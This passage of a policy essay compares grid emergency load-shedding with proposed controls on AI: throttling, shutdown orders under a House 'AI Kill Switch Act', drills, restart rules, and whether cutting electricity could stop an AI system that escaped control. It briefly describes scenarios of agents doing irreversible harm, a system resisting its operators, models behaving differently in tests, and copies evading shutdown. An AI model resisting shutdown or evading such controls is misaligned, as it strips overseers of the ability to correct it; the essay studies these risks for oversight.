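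Utilities tried to spare critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations, but their lists of these customers left out most of the gas production and processing facilities that the inquiry surveyed. Texas burns a great deal of gas to make electricity, and many gas facilities need electricity to run. When utilities cut off gas facilities, they reduced the fuel supply of the power plants that the cuts were meant to help. ERCOT had not anticipated this because it orders the cuts but does not choose which circuits to cut.

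The paperwork probably contributed. A facility had to apply for critical status, and the state's form said it did not cover "field services". FERC and NERC think this could have deterred gas producers from applying, even for important facilities.

The missing registrations worsened a severe fuel shortage that had already begun. The inquiry attributes between a fifth and a quarter of the fall in gas production to power loss, but it could not separate the power cuts that operators ordered from those caused by weather damage to lines. Freezing and other direct effects of the weather did much more damage. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60 per cent had already failed or reduced output by 14 February, before ERCOT cut off anyone.

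Being on a list did not guarantee supply either. When the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. A bad list can sometimes be corrected during an emergency. Two operators in the Southwest Power Pool, which neighbours ERCOT, contacted gas companies during the storm and either spared their facilities or confirmed that they had their own generators.

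### Why the outages did not rotate

Rotation keeps each outage short only if the utility has enough other circuits to take a turn. In Texas, at least 25 per cent of demand was reserved for the automatic relays. Utilities were also supposed to spare the circuits serving critical customers, including all the homes that happened to share them. On average, each remaining customer would be without power for this much of the day:

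hours without power = 24 × cut ÷ (100 − relay circuits − critical circuits)

All the quantities on the right except 24 are percentages of total demand. The cuts on 15 and 16 February ranged from 14 to 28 per cent. With a 28 per cent cut and no critical circuits, each customer would have been without power for about nine hours a day. If critical circuits had carried 25 per cent of demand, that would have risen to more than 13 hours. If they had carried 47 per cent, there would have been no other circuits to rotate the outages to, and the same customers would have stayed without power until the shortage eased.

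The critical shares here are illustrations, but utilities did run into this problem. Some had to switch off relay circuits by hand, so those circuits could no longer help if frequency fell sharply again. ERCOT's current guide lets a utility go below its 25 per cent relay requirement for this purpose only after it has shed all the other load it had set aside for manual cuts.

Each addition to the protected list makes the outages longer for everyone else, so a list can fail by including too much as well as by leaving out a gas plant.

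### What Texas changed

The state revised its form in March 2021 to clearly cover gas production, processing and pipelines. Senate Bill 3, which became law that June, created a committee to map the whole electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities, and to update the map every year. It also required the gas and electricity regulators to write rules on which gas facilities count as critical. Only a facility that has prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify. This makes sense because a frozen gas plant could make little use of scarce power.

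Other provisions on power cuts require utilities to tell households how to apply for protected status and the commission to examine whether companies followed their load-shedding plans. They also require at least one drill every summer and winter. ERCOT now requires transmission operators to work with local utilities to minimise overlap between the circuits used for manual cuts, those serving critical customers and those on automatic relays.

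Another complaint was that large industrial users kept their power. Travis Kavulla, a vice president at the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that millions of households lost power in the storm while nearby industrial sites "hummed along". Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that requires shutoff equipment for large new customers, is partly a response to that complaint.

### Graduated measures for AI

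The AI counterpart of this sequence goes back to a proposal for developers to adopt voluntarily. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, wanted developers to prepare restrictions that they could impose on a model already in use. Tests before release might miss a danger, and users might later find ways of making the model more capable. The paper, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, groups the restrictions into five kinds:

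- **User restrictions** block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
- **Frequency limits** cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
- **Capability restrictions** include filtering dangerous answers, shortening the text a model can take into account at once, and limiting how far it can act by itself.
- **Use restrictions** bar the model from high-stakes work, or from tools such as web browsing.
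- **Shutdown** ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting its power or destroying it.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) places such measures on a spectrum and says developers need thresholds for using them, backed by continuous monitoring. Some of the measures could act automatically, as relays do on a grid. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that happen too fast for people to respond, and manual triggers for problems that monitoring misses or decisions that need careful thought.

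But unlike megawatts, the measures are not interchangeable. O'Brien and colleagues call them a toolbox and expect developers to choose according to the threat. Filtering suits a model that might reveal how to make a biological weapon, while a limit on how often the model can be used suits one that is producing misinformation in bulk. Ranking the measures from mild to severe is still useful, because it discourages officials from shutting down a whole service when a filter would be enough. However, the ranking does not show which mild measure will work, and an official who tries each in turn could reach the right one too late.

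The toolbox also depends on the developer controlling access. According to the paper, most of these restrictions would be unenforceable for a model whose weights are public.

### Throttling in the AI Kill Switch Act

The House bill almost certainly borrowed from this work, because the bill's main section refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The framework includes throttling, limits on single capabilities, suspension, shutdown, and moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

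The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the AI Kill Switch Act would only require the Homeland Security Secretary to consider making developers able to throttle their systems. Its emergency clause cites the four capabilities that the bill makes compulsory, all of which stop the service, at least for particular accounts or uses. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* goes further than the text in reporting that the bill would require a throttling capability. Nikki Bhargava, a Reed Smith lawyer interviewed for the article, reads the bill as seeking a graduated response, which is probably what the sponsors want.

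An order to throttle might still be lawful, because the clause permits action "proportionate" to the incident, which "may include" the listed steps, and slowing a system is milder than stopping it. But if the Secretary's rules did not require companies to prepare for throttling, an official who wanted a 40 per cent reduction might get only a crude version of it, or a complete stop. Ordinary rate limits would help, but a company also needs to decide beforehand which customers to spare.

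Switching users to an older model as a fallback resembles ERCOT's transfer of customers to a neighbouring grid, because users keep some service while the main supply is in trouble. It works only if the older model lacks the dangerous ability. In Anthropic's tests, its small Haiku 4.5 wrote the same exploit as Fable 5, so switching Fable 5's users to Haiku would have kept the service running without removing the danger.

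### A service told to cut output by 40 per cent

Suppose a model handles 1,000 requests a second. Protected customers, such as emergency services, send 100 of them, paying customers 600 and free users 300. The government orders a 40 per cent cut, so the company may answer only 600 requests a second. It could divide those among the three groups in at least three ways.

| Tier | Before the order | Same cut for all | Protected tier spared | Free tier cut first |
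|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Paid | 600 | 360 | 333 | 500 |
| Free | 300 | 180 | 167 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Sparing the protected tier raises everyone else's cut from 40 to about 44 per cent, for the same reason that the outages in Texas grew longer. Cutting the free tier first is closest to the grid sequence, because free users resemble interruptible customers, who accept a less secure supply in return for money or a lower price. A company left to choose would very likely do this, since it would keep most of its revenue.

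The order would also have to define output. A megawatt is the same amount of power whoever uses it, but AI requests differ in how much computing they need. One might be for a recipe, and another might set an agent to work for several hours. A company could answer 40 per cent fewer requests and do nearly as much computing as before by dropping the short ones.

### Protected customers of an AI service

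O'Brien and colleagues include a protected list in one of their scenarios. A developer raises the hourly limit on customers' prompts, which lets agents that used to stall after a few minutes run for much longer. People use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance. It then contacts the safety-critical customers it had not approved to discuss switching to other systems. These customers are in much the same position as the Texas gas producers.

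A developer might not know whom to contact. A hospital may reach a model through another company's software, and the developer then sees only the software company's account. The developer could also overlook its own needs. If it uses the same model to review what agents have done, slowing those reviews would weaken monitoring when it matters most, much as cutting power to gas facilities reduced the supply of power.

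The Texas examples suggest that an AI developer should not wait for critical customers to apply for that status. It could require business customers to disclose whether hospitals or utilities depend on their products, then map those dependencies and update the map, as Texas does for its electricity supply chain.

Protecting some users from cuts carries a risk on an AI service that it does not carry on a grid. In another of the paper's scenarios, people use a rival model with leaked weights to defeat a developer's filters, and the developer's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a way to make airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping the service open for approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts and continue the attack. A hospital that keeps its electricity during a shortage uses some power, but nobody can use its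 connection to make the whole grid fail. An approved AI account would need strong security, and even then the developer might have to close it.

### Even cuts and targeted cuts

A user's price tier has little to do with how dangerous the user is. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 requests a second, suppose that 20 come from criminals using paid accounts. If the company cuts the free tier first, the paid tier shrinks by a sixth, and the criminals still get about 17 requests a second answered. Spreading the same total cut evenly across all users would leave them with 12. Suspending their accounts would leave them with none and reduce the service's traffic by only 2 per cent.

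An even cut can still reduce harm that grows with volume, but how much it helps depends on how often each attempt succeeds. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, cutting 1,000 attempts to 600 lowers the chance of at least one success from 9.5 to 5.8 per cent. If each attempt has a one in 100 chance, that chance falls only from almost 100 per cent to 99.8 per cent. A 40 per cent cut therefore barely lowers the risk when success is fairly easy and one success is enough to do serious damage. Attackers may also avoid their share of the cut. If the company caps each account, someone with 500 accounts can spread the work among them, while an honest customer with one account hits the limit.

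Cutting all users or agents equally is more useful for buying time when nobody knows which of them are the problem. In the earlier safety margin example, a misbehaving agent needed 60 minutes to do irreversible harm, but the company would have taken 65 to notice and stop it. If the company slows every agent by 40 per cent, the harm would take 100 minutes, leaving the company a margin of 35. The reviewers also have fewer new actions to check, so they can start to catch up. The company is short of capacity to monitor its agents, and any reduction in their activity eases that shortage, just as any reduction in demand eases a power shortage.

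Grid operators also face problems that need a targeted response. When a line is overloaded, cutting demand hundreds of miles away may not relieve it, so they have to cut demand where it will. During the 2021 storm, MISO and a local operator cut 140 megawatts to relieve overloaded lines, separately from the cuts MISO made because it was short of power. A jailbreak or a stolen account is more like an overloaded line than a general shortage.

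The best order of measures for AI may therefore sometimes be the reverse of the grid's. A grid operator cuts selected customers first and spreads the cuts widely only if that is not enough. An AI company that does not yet know the source of the danger might slow everyone first, then narrow the restriction as it learns more. In the hourly cap scenario, the developer takes several months to identify and restrict the attackers, and only then lifts the cap for everyone else.

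## Carrying out an order and returning to service

Somebody has to carry out an emergency order, whether by opening the right switches to shed 100 megawatts or by changing the software that serves an AI model. Grid companies have made this step routine, with standard wording, certified staff and regular rehearsals. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to keep the technical means of stopping a model, but it leaves out most of these practices.

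### From the control room to the switch

Control-room staff still give many instructions by voice, and a misheard one can black out the wrong district or energise a line that someone is repairing. NERC's *COM-002-4*, the North American standard for spoken operating instructions, requires the receiver to repeat the instruction, though not necessarily word for word. The sender then confirms the repetition or gives the instruction again. If the receiver doesn't answer or hasn't understood, the sender must take another step, such as calling another control room. In the earlier example of a 1,000-megawatt shortage, the operator would wait to hear Utility A repeat "225 megawatts".

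Companies must also write their protocols for these calls in advance, train staff on them and assess every year whether staff follow them, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rule that approved this standard, *Communications Reliability Standards*.

The same method applies all the way down to the person at the switch. The *Communications* rules of Snohomish PUD, a public utility in Washington State, require the system operator to speak directly to the employee in charge of the switch. Both must identify themselves first.

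Many switches can be operated remotely. The control room sends a command over the utility's communications network, a mechanism opens the breaker, and the breaker sends back its new position. Meters on the line show the current falling to zero within seconds, so the operator can check that a utility has made its cut without relying on the utility's report. Customers' meters provide a second record for settling disputes.

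Operators of the high-voltage grid in North America must pass an exam to be certified and keep training to stay certified. They rehearse load shedding and restarting the grid after a total blackout. Every two years NERC also runs GridEx, a large exercise in which utilities and government agencies respond to a simulated attack. Shift operators also need authority to cut customers off without asking a manager, because there may be no time to reach one, as was the case at ERCOT at 1:55 a.m. on 15 February 2021.

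Reducing demand too quickly can leave a grid with a sudden surplus of power, which can be as dangerous as a shortage. In 2026, data centres dropped 3,000 megawatts of demand from PJM's grid within seconds, as Savalia (2026) recounts in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. In the trials that *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* describes, each instruction to a computing cluster therefore specified the size of the reduction, its start and duration, and how fast to ramp down and back up.

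### Why power comes back in stages

On the North American grid, the reliability coordinator that declared an energy emergency also ends it. It does so at the request of the area that was short of power, once that area can again meet its demand and hold its required reserves, so the same measurements are used to declare the emergency and to end it. An emergency can continue well after forced power cuts stop. ERCOT ended its last forced cuts late on 17 February 2021 but did not return to normal operations until the morning of 19 February.

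Utilities wait for the operator's instruction before reconnecting anyone, because restoring everyone at once could cause a second emergency. Customers who have been without power draw more than usual when it returns. Heaters normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long winter outage every house is cold and they all start together. Suppose the operator has 300 megawatts to spare beyond its reserves, and returning circuits draw twice their normal load. It can first reconnect only circuits that normally use a total of 150 megawatts, and must let their demand settle before reconnecting more.

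Power usually returns faster after a small fault. Many local lines have a device called a recloser, which cuts the power when it detects a fault and automatically restores it a moment later. It does this because most faults are brief, such as a branch brushing a wire. If the fault remains after a few attempts, the recloser leaves the power off until a crew has inspected the line.

### Stopping a model that its developer serves

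Suppose the Homeland Security Secretary orders a developer to suspend one model. Large online services already keep engineers on call day and night for breakdowns, so somebody will probably answer. That person first has to confirm that the caller is from the government, since a convincing hoax could take a service away from millions of people. Checking a list of named officials and calling them back on a known number would be much faster than asking a lawyer to verify the caller.

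The engineer then needs an instruction that the company can carry out. An instruction based on grid practice would name the model and version, the services covered, the restriction, the start time and the review time. Repeating it back would catch misheard words and give the engineer a chance to point out its effects. If the June directive had come in a live call, an Anthropic engineer could have replied that it would cut off every American customer as well, and the official could have decided whether to go ahead.

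When a developer serves a model only through its own interface, the technical part of carrying out an order can take minutes. The developer can set the software that handles requests to refuse one account, lower everyone's limits, switch off a tool such as web browsing, or refuse all requests for the model. Anthropic took hours in June, but that included working out what the letter required.

Requests already under way need a separate decision. A chatbot's answer will finish in seconds, but an agent may be halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another. Stopping it could leave both databases wrong, while letting it finish could take an hour. An order could reasonably let low-risk tasks reach a safe stopping point, unless the agent itself is the danger.

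Stopping a very popular model might also disrupt the power grid, because its chips would suddenly use much less power. The developer can avoid this without delaying the stop by refusing requests immediately, giving the chips other work, and then gradually reducing that work.

### When somebody else runs the copy

If a cloud company only rents out the machines, the developer can stop its own software on them. But if the cloud company sells access to the model under its own name, its staff usually have to make the change, so they need to get the same call as the developer, at the same time.

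| Who runs the copy | Who can stop it | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, on owned or rented machines | The developer's on-call staff | Refuse requests within minutes |
| A cloud company serving its own clients | The cloud company's staff | Pass on the order and rely on the contract |
| A customer with a licensed copy | The customer | Ask, withhold updates or enforce the licence |
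| Anyone who has downloaded published weights | Whoever holds the copy | Almost nothing |

Unless the developer built in a way to switch off licensed copies, it has to rely on the licence. The licence could require the customer to keep somebody on call, stop the model on notice and confirm that it has stopped. That would give the developer a useful legal claim against a customer who refused, but enforcing it would be slow.

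Most businesses depend on a model that only somebody else can stop. Nikki Bhargava, the lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, said some companies already ask AI vendors for shutdown provisions in their contracts. They worry about a system misbehaving inside their own software, and they lack the technical access to build a shutdown control themselves. She thinks the function has to exist in the model first, so that companies building on it can pass it along. A customer with such a clause would know whom to contact about a shutdown, but would still need a plan for working without the model.

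### The Phoenix field trial

The best-documented test of selectively reducing AI computing took place in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips running training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference. The software came from Emerald AI, a company that employed ten of the paper's fifteen authors.

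Each job had a label stating how much slowing its user would accept, measured as the drop in average output over three to six hours. The strictest label allowed no drop, and the others allowed up to 10, 25 or 50 per cent. The software could cap the power each chip drew, pause a job, or give a job fewer chips. Before pausing a training job, it saved the job's progress so that the work could resume later.

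Local utilities set the requirements for the test. On two days of high demand, the cluster had to reduce its power by 25 per cent over 15 minutes, hold the reduction for three hours and return over another 15 minutes, without "snap back", a surge above its earlier level once the event ended. It did so both times. In a third test, modelled on a California emergency of 2020, it cut its power by 15 per cent and then another 10 when a second instruction came. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, no job lost more output than its label allowed.

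Colangelo and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the slowdown among jobs. Pausing the most flexible jobs first affected the fewest jobs. Slowing jobs in proportion to their flexibility labels, with power caps and some pausing, gave the best balance between total output and the number of jobs affected. A developer under a throttling order would face the same choice, and the trial suggests that software can carry out either policy accurately.

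Protecting some jobs means deeper cuts for the rest. In one of the test mixtures, live inference that could not be slowed occupied 14 of 32 machines. If every machine drew the same power, cutting the cluster's power by 25 per cent would mean cutting power to the other 18 machines by 44 per cent. The trial did slow some inference, but only work that could wait, such as processing a large batch of documents. An emergency order would mostly concern real-time answers, which the software did not slow, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a company could ration them.

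### Larger trials, and what a power meter misses

Trials in 2026 tested faster responses under less predictable conditions. At a 130-kilowatt cluster in London, grid partners sent 22 sets of instructions containing more than 200 separate targets, some with no warning. The software met every target without advance information about which jobs would start or finish next. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* reports that separate meters on the equipment racks helped validate the chips' own power readings. Separate metering is closer to how a utility would check compliance.

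In March 2026, Emerald AI announced a trial in Hillsboro, Oregon, which it called its largest and most advanced with Nvidia so far. Portland General Electric, the local utility, sent the commands. The cluster cut its power by at least 25 per cent for more than six hours on each of three consecutive days, and it sustained a response to a simulated emergency for 24 hours. The announcement gives the cut as a percentage but does not state the size of the cluster.

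Sivaram (2026) wrote in September, in *Data centers can be good citizens*, that the next test, at a commercial-scale site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia, would start later in the year. The site is more than 700 times as large as the London cluster. Sivaram runs Emerald AI, so he has an interest in the outcome. He also cites Google's nationwide arrangements to reduce demand by roughly a gigawatt. Georgia Power has a 25-year agreement that allows it to reduce supply to a planned OpenAI site, which is expected to need about 3,200 megawatts and would offer up to 1,000 of them as flexible demand.

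All of these are meant to save power, which is a poor proxy for restraining a model. Colangelo and colleagues found that capping a chip's power often reduced its output only slightly. A company could therefore cut its electricity use by a quarter and still answer nearly as many requests. That would help a utility, but an official trying to slow a dangerous system would slow it by much less than a quarter.

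Another trial shows why an order to a single site may not reduce inference. The researchers limited the chips in a Virginia cluster to 375 watts each for three hours, while a second cluster near Chicago ran the same model. Software automatically moved about a tenth of the simulated traffic to Chicago, where output rose as Virginia's fell. Users in Virginia waited on average about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin. This relieved the local grid but left total output roughly unchanged. To reduce inference, a throttling order would have to limit the whole service, wherever it runs.

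### Proving that a model has stopped

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company that receives an emergency order must do several things besides obeying it, all "as soon as practicable". One is to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system has been running). Investigators would need both to work out what went wrong, and a company that wiped its machines would destroy that evidence. The preserved weights would still contain whatever made the model dangerous, so they need secure storage, which the bill does not mention.

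The company must also notify each operator and user, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them. This duty begins only when the company receives the order, so customers may learn of the order after the model has stopped. The bill does not require anyone to estimate how long the stop will last.

Finally, the company must confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another kind of forensic review. As worded, the duty to verify depends on the company's confirmation, which is odd because a company that never confirms needs checking most. The Secretary could still use separate powers to investigate and demand documents.

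A complete stop is fairly easy to check. An inspector can send test requests, confirm that the service refuses them and compare the results with the company's logs. Partial measures are much harder to check. For a 40 per cent cut, the inspector needs an agreed baseline and a count of the work done at every site, including those run by cloud companies. Checking that a developer has disabled one capability means trying to use it in many different ways, and a long run of refusals would not prove that it was gone.

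A clause near the end of the bill could undermine all this by excusing any violation caused by a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. The clause sets no limit on how serious the defect may be. The sponsors probably had minor faults in mind, but the same sentence already excuses minor violations separately. Under a literal reading, a developer whose off switch failed during a real emergency would owe no fine if it repaired the switch within 30 days. A law could fix this by allowing the 30 days only for defects that a company finds in a drill.

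### Drills for an AI shutdown

The bill does not require drills, although an official could plausibly interpret the duty to "maintain" the ability to stop a system as requiring regular testing. The Secretary would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system. These are due three months after the compulsory rules, so companies might have to comply before seeing any guidance.

RAND, the American research organisation, had recommended more than this a year earlier. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and found that developers' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. They wanted developers to write well-defined escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare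 fast, flexible containment measures. They also called for closer coordination among developers, government departments and AI safety institutes.

Governments have rehearsed the top of this chain. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during an AI crisis. The participants wanted a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. But an exercise for advisers cannot test whether, for example, the developer's night shift has permission to turn the model off.

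A variation on the earlier example about triggers shows how much that permission matters. In the original, the company took 10 minutes to stop a misbehaving agent and had 30 minutes to spare. If the software could stop the agent in one minute but the engineer needed 25 minutes to reach someone authorized to approve it, stopping would take 26 minutes and the margin would shrink to 14. Giving the engineer authority to act would save 25 minutes, while making the software twice as fast would save only 30 seconds.

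A useful drill would start with an unannounced call from the government, end when the last copy of the AI system covered by the order had stopped, and be timed by someone outside the company. It should include the cloud companies and sometimes take place at night or on a holiday. The company should also practise the milder measures, because if it has rehearsed only a full shutdown, it will tend to choose one.

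A developer could practise carrying out an order to slow or stop its AI system without switching off a hospital's software. It could run the drill on a separate copy of the service, or on a small share of real traffic whose users have agreed to it. Important customers should practise too, by moving to their backup for an hour and seeing what breaks. The developer would need to repeat the drill after any major change to its serving system, because a switch that worked before the change may control very little afterwards.

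### When a stopped model may return

The bill does not say when an order ends. The trigger can't settle this, because it will always be true that a covered incident has occurred, whereas low power reserves can recover. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but only within 48 hours of the order. That allows it to argue that the order was wrong, but a company that accepted the order and spent three weeks fixing its model would need another way to get the order lifted.

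A restart rule could distinguish between causes, as a recloser crudely does. Gruetzemacher would let circuit-breakers for accidents reset quickly and keep his other measures in place until verification. If a faulty update made a model misbehave, the developer might restore the previous version and resume within hours. If users had found a way around a filter, someone other than the developer should test the new filter before service resumes. A system that had resisted its operators should stay off longer, until researchers could explain why it resisted. Tests alone would be weak evidence in that case because, as Somani and colleagues point out, models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

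The bill could also name who decides whether to lift an order. The simplest arrangement would be for the Secretary to lift it on the written advice of the people who tested the repair, with a published account of what they checked. This would replace the private letters used to end the June controls.

Returning in stages makes sense for AI too. Part of the reason is the same as on a grid, since customers' software will have queued up work and may send it all at once. The larger reason is that a small group of users can reveal whether the repair works before everyone depends on it. How long that stage should last depends on how rare the failure is. If it happens in a fraction *p* of requests, and monitors always recognise it, the number of requests needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once is about:

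3 ÷ p

Testing for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests means watching 30,000 requests. A service that normally handles 1,000 requests a second could readmit 1 per cent of its traffic and reach that number in 50 minutes. For a failure that occurs once in ten million requests, the same stage would take about 35 days. Few companies or officials would wait that long, so most would have to rely much more on knowing what had caused the failure.

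## Whether cutting electricity could stop an AI system

An AI model stops when its chips lose power, and utilities can already disconnect a data centre without the AI developer's help. But Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, concluded that American authorities could not count on cutting electricity to stop a dangerous system. They found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that backup generators might keep the data centre running even if officials did.

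### Six steps, with the plug last

The Brown paper sets out six ways of stopping an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the activity | Developer or deployer | Nobody notices it |
| Disconnect the system from networks and revoke its credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Developer or cloud company | Some accounts are unknown to the operators |
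| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many companies have to act, under laws that are ill-suited or untested |
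| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system also runs abroad |

Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive measure. Revoking a password affects one agent, and shutting down a model affects that model's users, but cutting power to a building affects every machine inside it.

Officials would need to consider cutting electricity only if the other steps had failed. Those steps could fail because the developer was unable to act or was unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons, because the monitoring was unreliable, or because the people in charge did not agree in time that they had lost control. The paper also concedes that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move to other machines faster than officials can find it.

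Colgan and colleagues therefore focus on a moderately dangerous system running on machines that officials can identify. Their main example is the cyber firm that adapts a licensed model and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, its agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments. In a much larger catastrophe, officials might ignore legal obstacles and deal with the lawsuits later.

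This case is sensible to study but fairly narrow. It requires a developer who cannot stop the system and a building operator who will not help, even though most operators would have good reason to help once they learned what a tenant's machines were doing. The system also has to be in a place where officials can cut the power. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. The paper itself calls cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

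### Fast switches and slow authority

According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the problem is mainly legal, because American electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site over what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away.

Grid equipment is fast enough to cut power in an emergency, since a utility can open a remote-controlled breaker in seconds. During a heatwave in early July 2026, the grid operator PJM warned data centres to be ready to move to backup generators within 15 minutes (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*).

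It is much harder to say who could order the utility to open it. A grid operator's authority comes from its duty to keep the grid stable, and PJM doubts that it can cut off data centres even for that purpose. When it proposed in August to force them onto backup power during shortages, it said it could not currently curtail their supply and would need state governments to cooperate, according to the Reuters report that Slashdot quotes. The Energy Secretary can act without the states under section 202(c), but that provision is mostly about running equipment. The utility generally has to supply any customer who pays and follows the terms of service. If it cut one off at an official's request, without a clear legal order, it could face a large claim for damages.

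The remaining option is the courts, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route if private companies will not act voluntarily. Officials could ask a judge to order the data centre's operator to shut the machines down. They would have to identify the machines, present their evidence and cite the law that allows the order, and the operator would probably want to reply. A delay of a few days might be tolerable if the agent has already spent weeks breaking into companies, but not if it is about to do something irreversible.

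The finding that officials could not act fast enough applies only if they have to force a shutdown. In June Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving a letter with a doubtful legal basis, and a utility or data centre owner might comply as readily. But Anthropic was withdrawing its own product and had a continuing relationship with the government to protect, whereas a utility would be cutting off another company's business.

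### Powers granted to protect the grid

Officials may generally use a statutory power only for the purposes the legislature intended. Lawmakers and regulators granted curtailment powers to keep the grid working, so a data centre owner would have a strong case against an official who used them to regulate software. The owner could ask a court to restore the supply, and would only need to show that there was plenty of electricity that day.

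If an official described the problem as a shortage, a court could examine whether that was the real reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against the Commerce Department over a citizenship question on the census because the department's stated reason appeared contrived.

Section 202(c) allows for emergencies due to "other causes", and an official could try to apply those words to an AI system that was attacking power companies, as the agent in the Brown scenario might. The official would still have to meet the D.C. Circuit's standard in the Campbell case, and the list of permitted measures does not include disconnection. The argument would be even weaker against a system that was emptying bank accounts without affecting the grid.

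In Texas, the equipment to cut power may be in place without the authority to use it. The breakers that utilities install under Senate Bill 6 will work at any time, but the law's curtailment protocol covers only firm load shedding.

Australian law may be more flexible. AEMO might be able to use its public safety power to tell a network company to cut off a data centre even when electricity was plentiful. But a court might find that Parliament meant that power only for dangers from the electricity system itself, such as live cables near a bushfire.

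Even cutting power to protect the grid is legally contested. The Associated Press reported that when PJM suggested new data centres might not be guaranteed electricity in a power emergency, many in the industry questioned its authority to enforce this. If PJM's authority to cut off a data centre during a shortage is in doubt, cutting one off because of a misbehaving program would need new legislation.

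### The Winter Storm Fern orders

In January 2026 the US government came closer than before to ordering data centres off the grid. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had complained in December 2025 that data centres' backup generators were "just sitting there" while utilities struggled to meet demand. On 22 January, as Winter Storm Fern approached, he wrote to grid operators telling them to be ready to use the generators.

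The first order, for ERCOT in Texas, ran from 24 to 27 January. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Orders to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) announced two more on 26 January, for PJM and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas. The department's *Energy Department Extends Emergency Orders in the Carolinas and Mid-Atlantic* (2026) moved the end date of the PJM order from 31 January to 2 February and that of the Duke order from 30 January to 3 February.

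The terms of the PJM order appear in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*. PJM could direct backup generators to run at data centres and other large industrial and commercial sites, but only as a last resort before declaring a level 3 emergency, or during one. The order exempted generators serving critical needs, and gave these examples:

- defence and homeland security sites, first responders and air traffic control
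- hospitals and 911 call centres
- water treatment and wastewater plants
- natural gas pipelines and gathering facilities

The last item covers some of the gas facilities that Texas utilities cut off in 2021, with disastrous results. PJM also had to send the department a list of every generator it used, within a day of using it.

PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) describes how PJM would reach data centres indirectly. PJM would contact the companies that own the transmission lines, which would contact the local utilities, which would contact their customers. The line owners wanted each customer to be contacted through its usual account representative. PJM added two steps to its emergency manual, a warning and then an instruction to use the generators, both to be taken before it warned of forced power cuts. It also expected to need more coordination with the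 states, because they regulate the local utilities' emergency procedures.

Estimates of how much power these generators could supply differed widely. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026) put unused backup generation at more than 35 gigawatts nationwide. Analysts at Capstone, a research firm, thought federal data supported only about 9 gigawatts, including power companies' own generators, and said some of this capacity was already in paid schemes to reduce demand. Utility Dive reported that they called the orders "a political tactic to appear more prepared". Three days after the order took effect, PJM's spokesman said PJM was still working out who had backup generation, how quickly they could switch to it and how it was connected.

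PJM did not use the authority that winter, but obtained it again in May and July. The Department of Energy's July order, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), records that evening peak conditions on 2 July "nearly compelled" PJM to use it. PJM did not do so, Hoplamazian reports, and the Southwest Power Pool had not used its own summer authority either. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that in October the government issued another emergency order that let a grid operator direct large customers to backup power.

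These orders became fairly routine within a year, but the two operators had not yet tested whether the chain of calls worked. An official who wanted to use a similar chain against an AI system would also have to explain to an account representative that the emergency was unrelated to the weather.

### A disconnected data centre can keep computing

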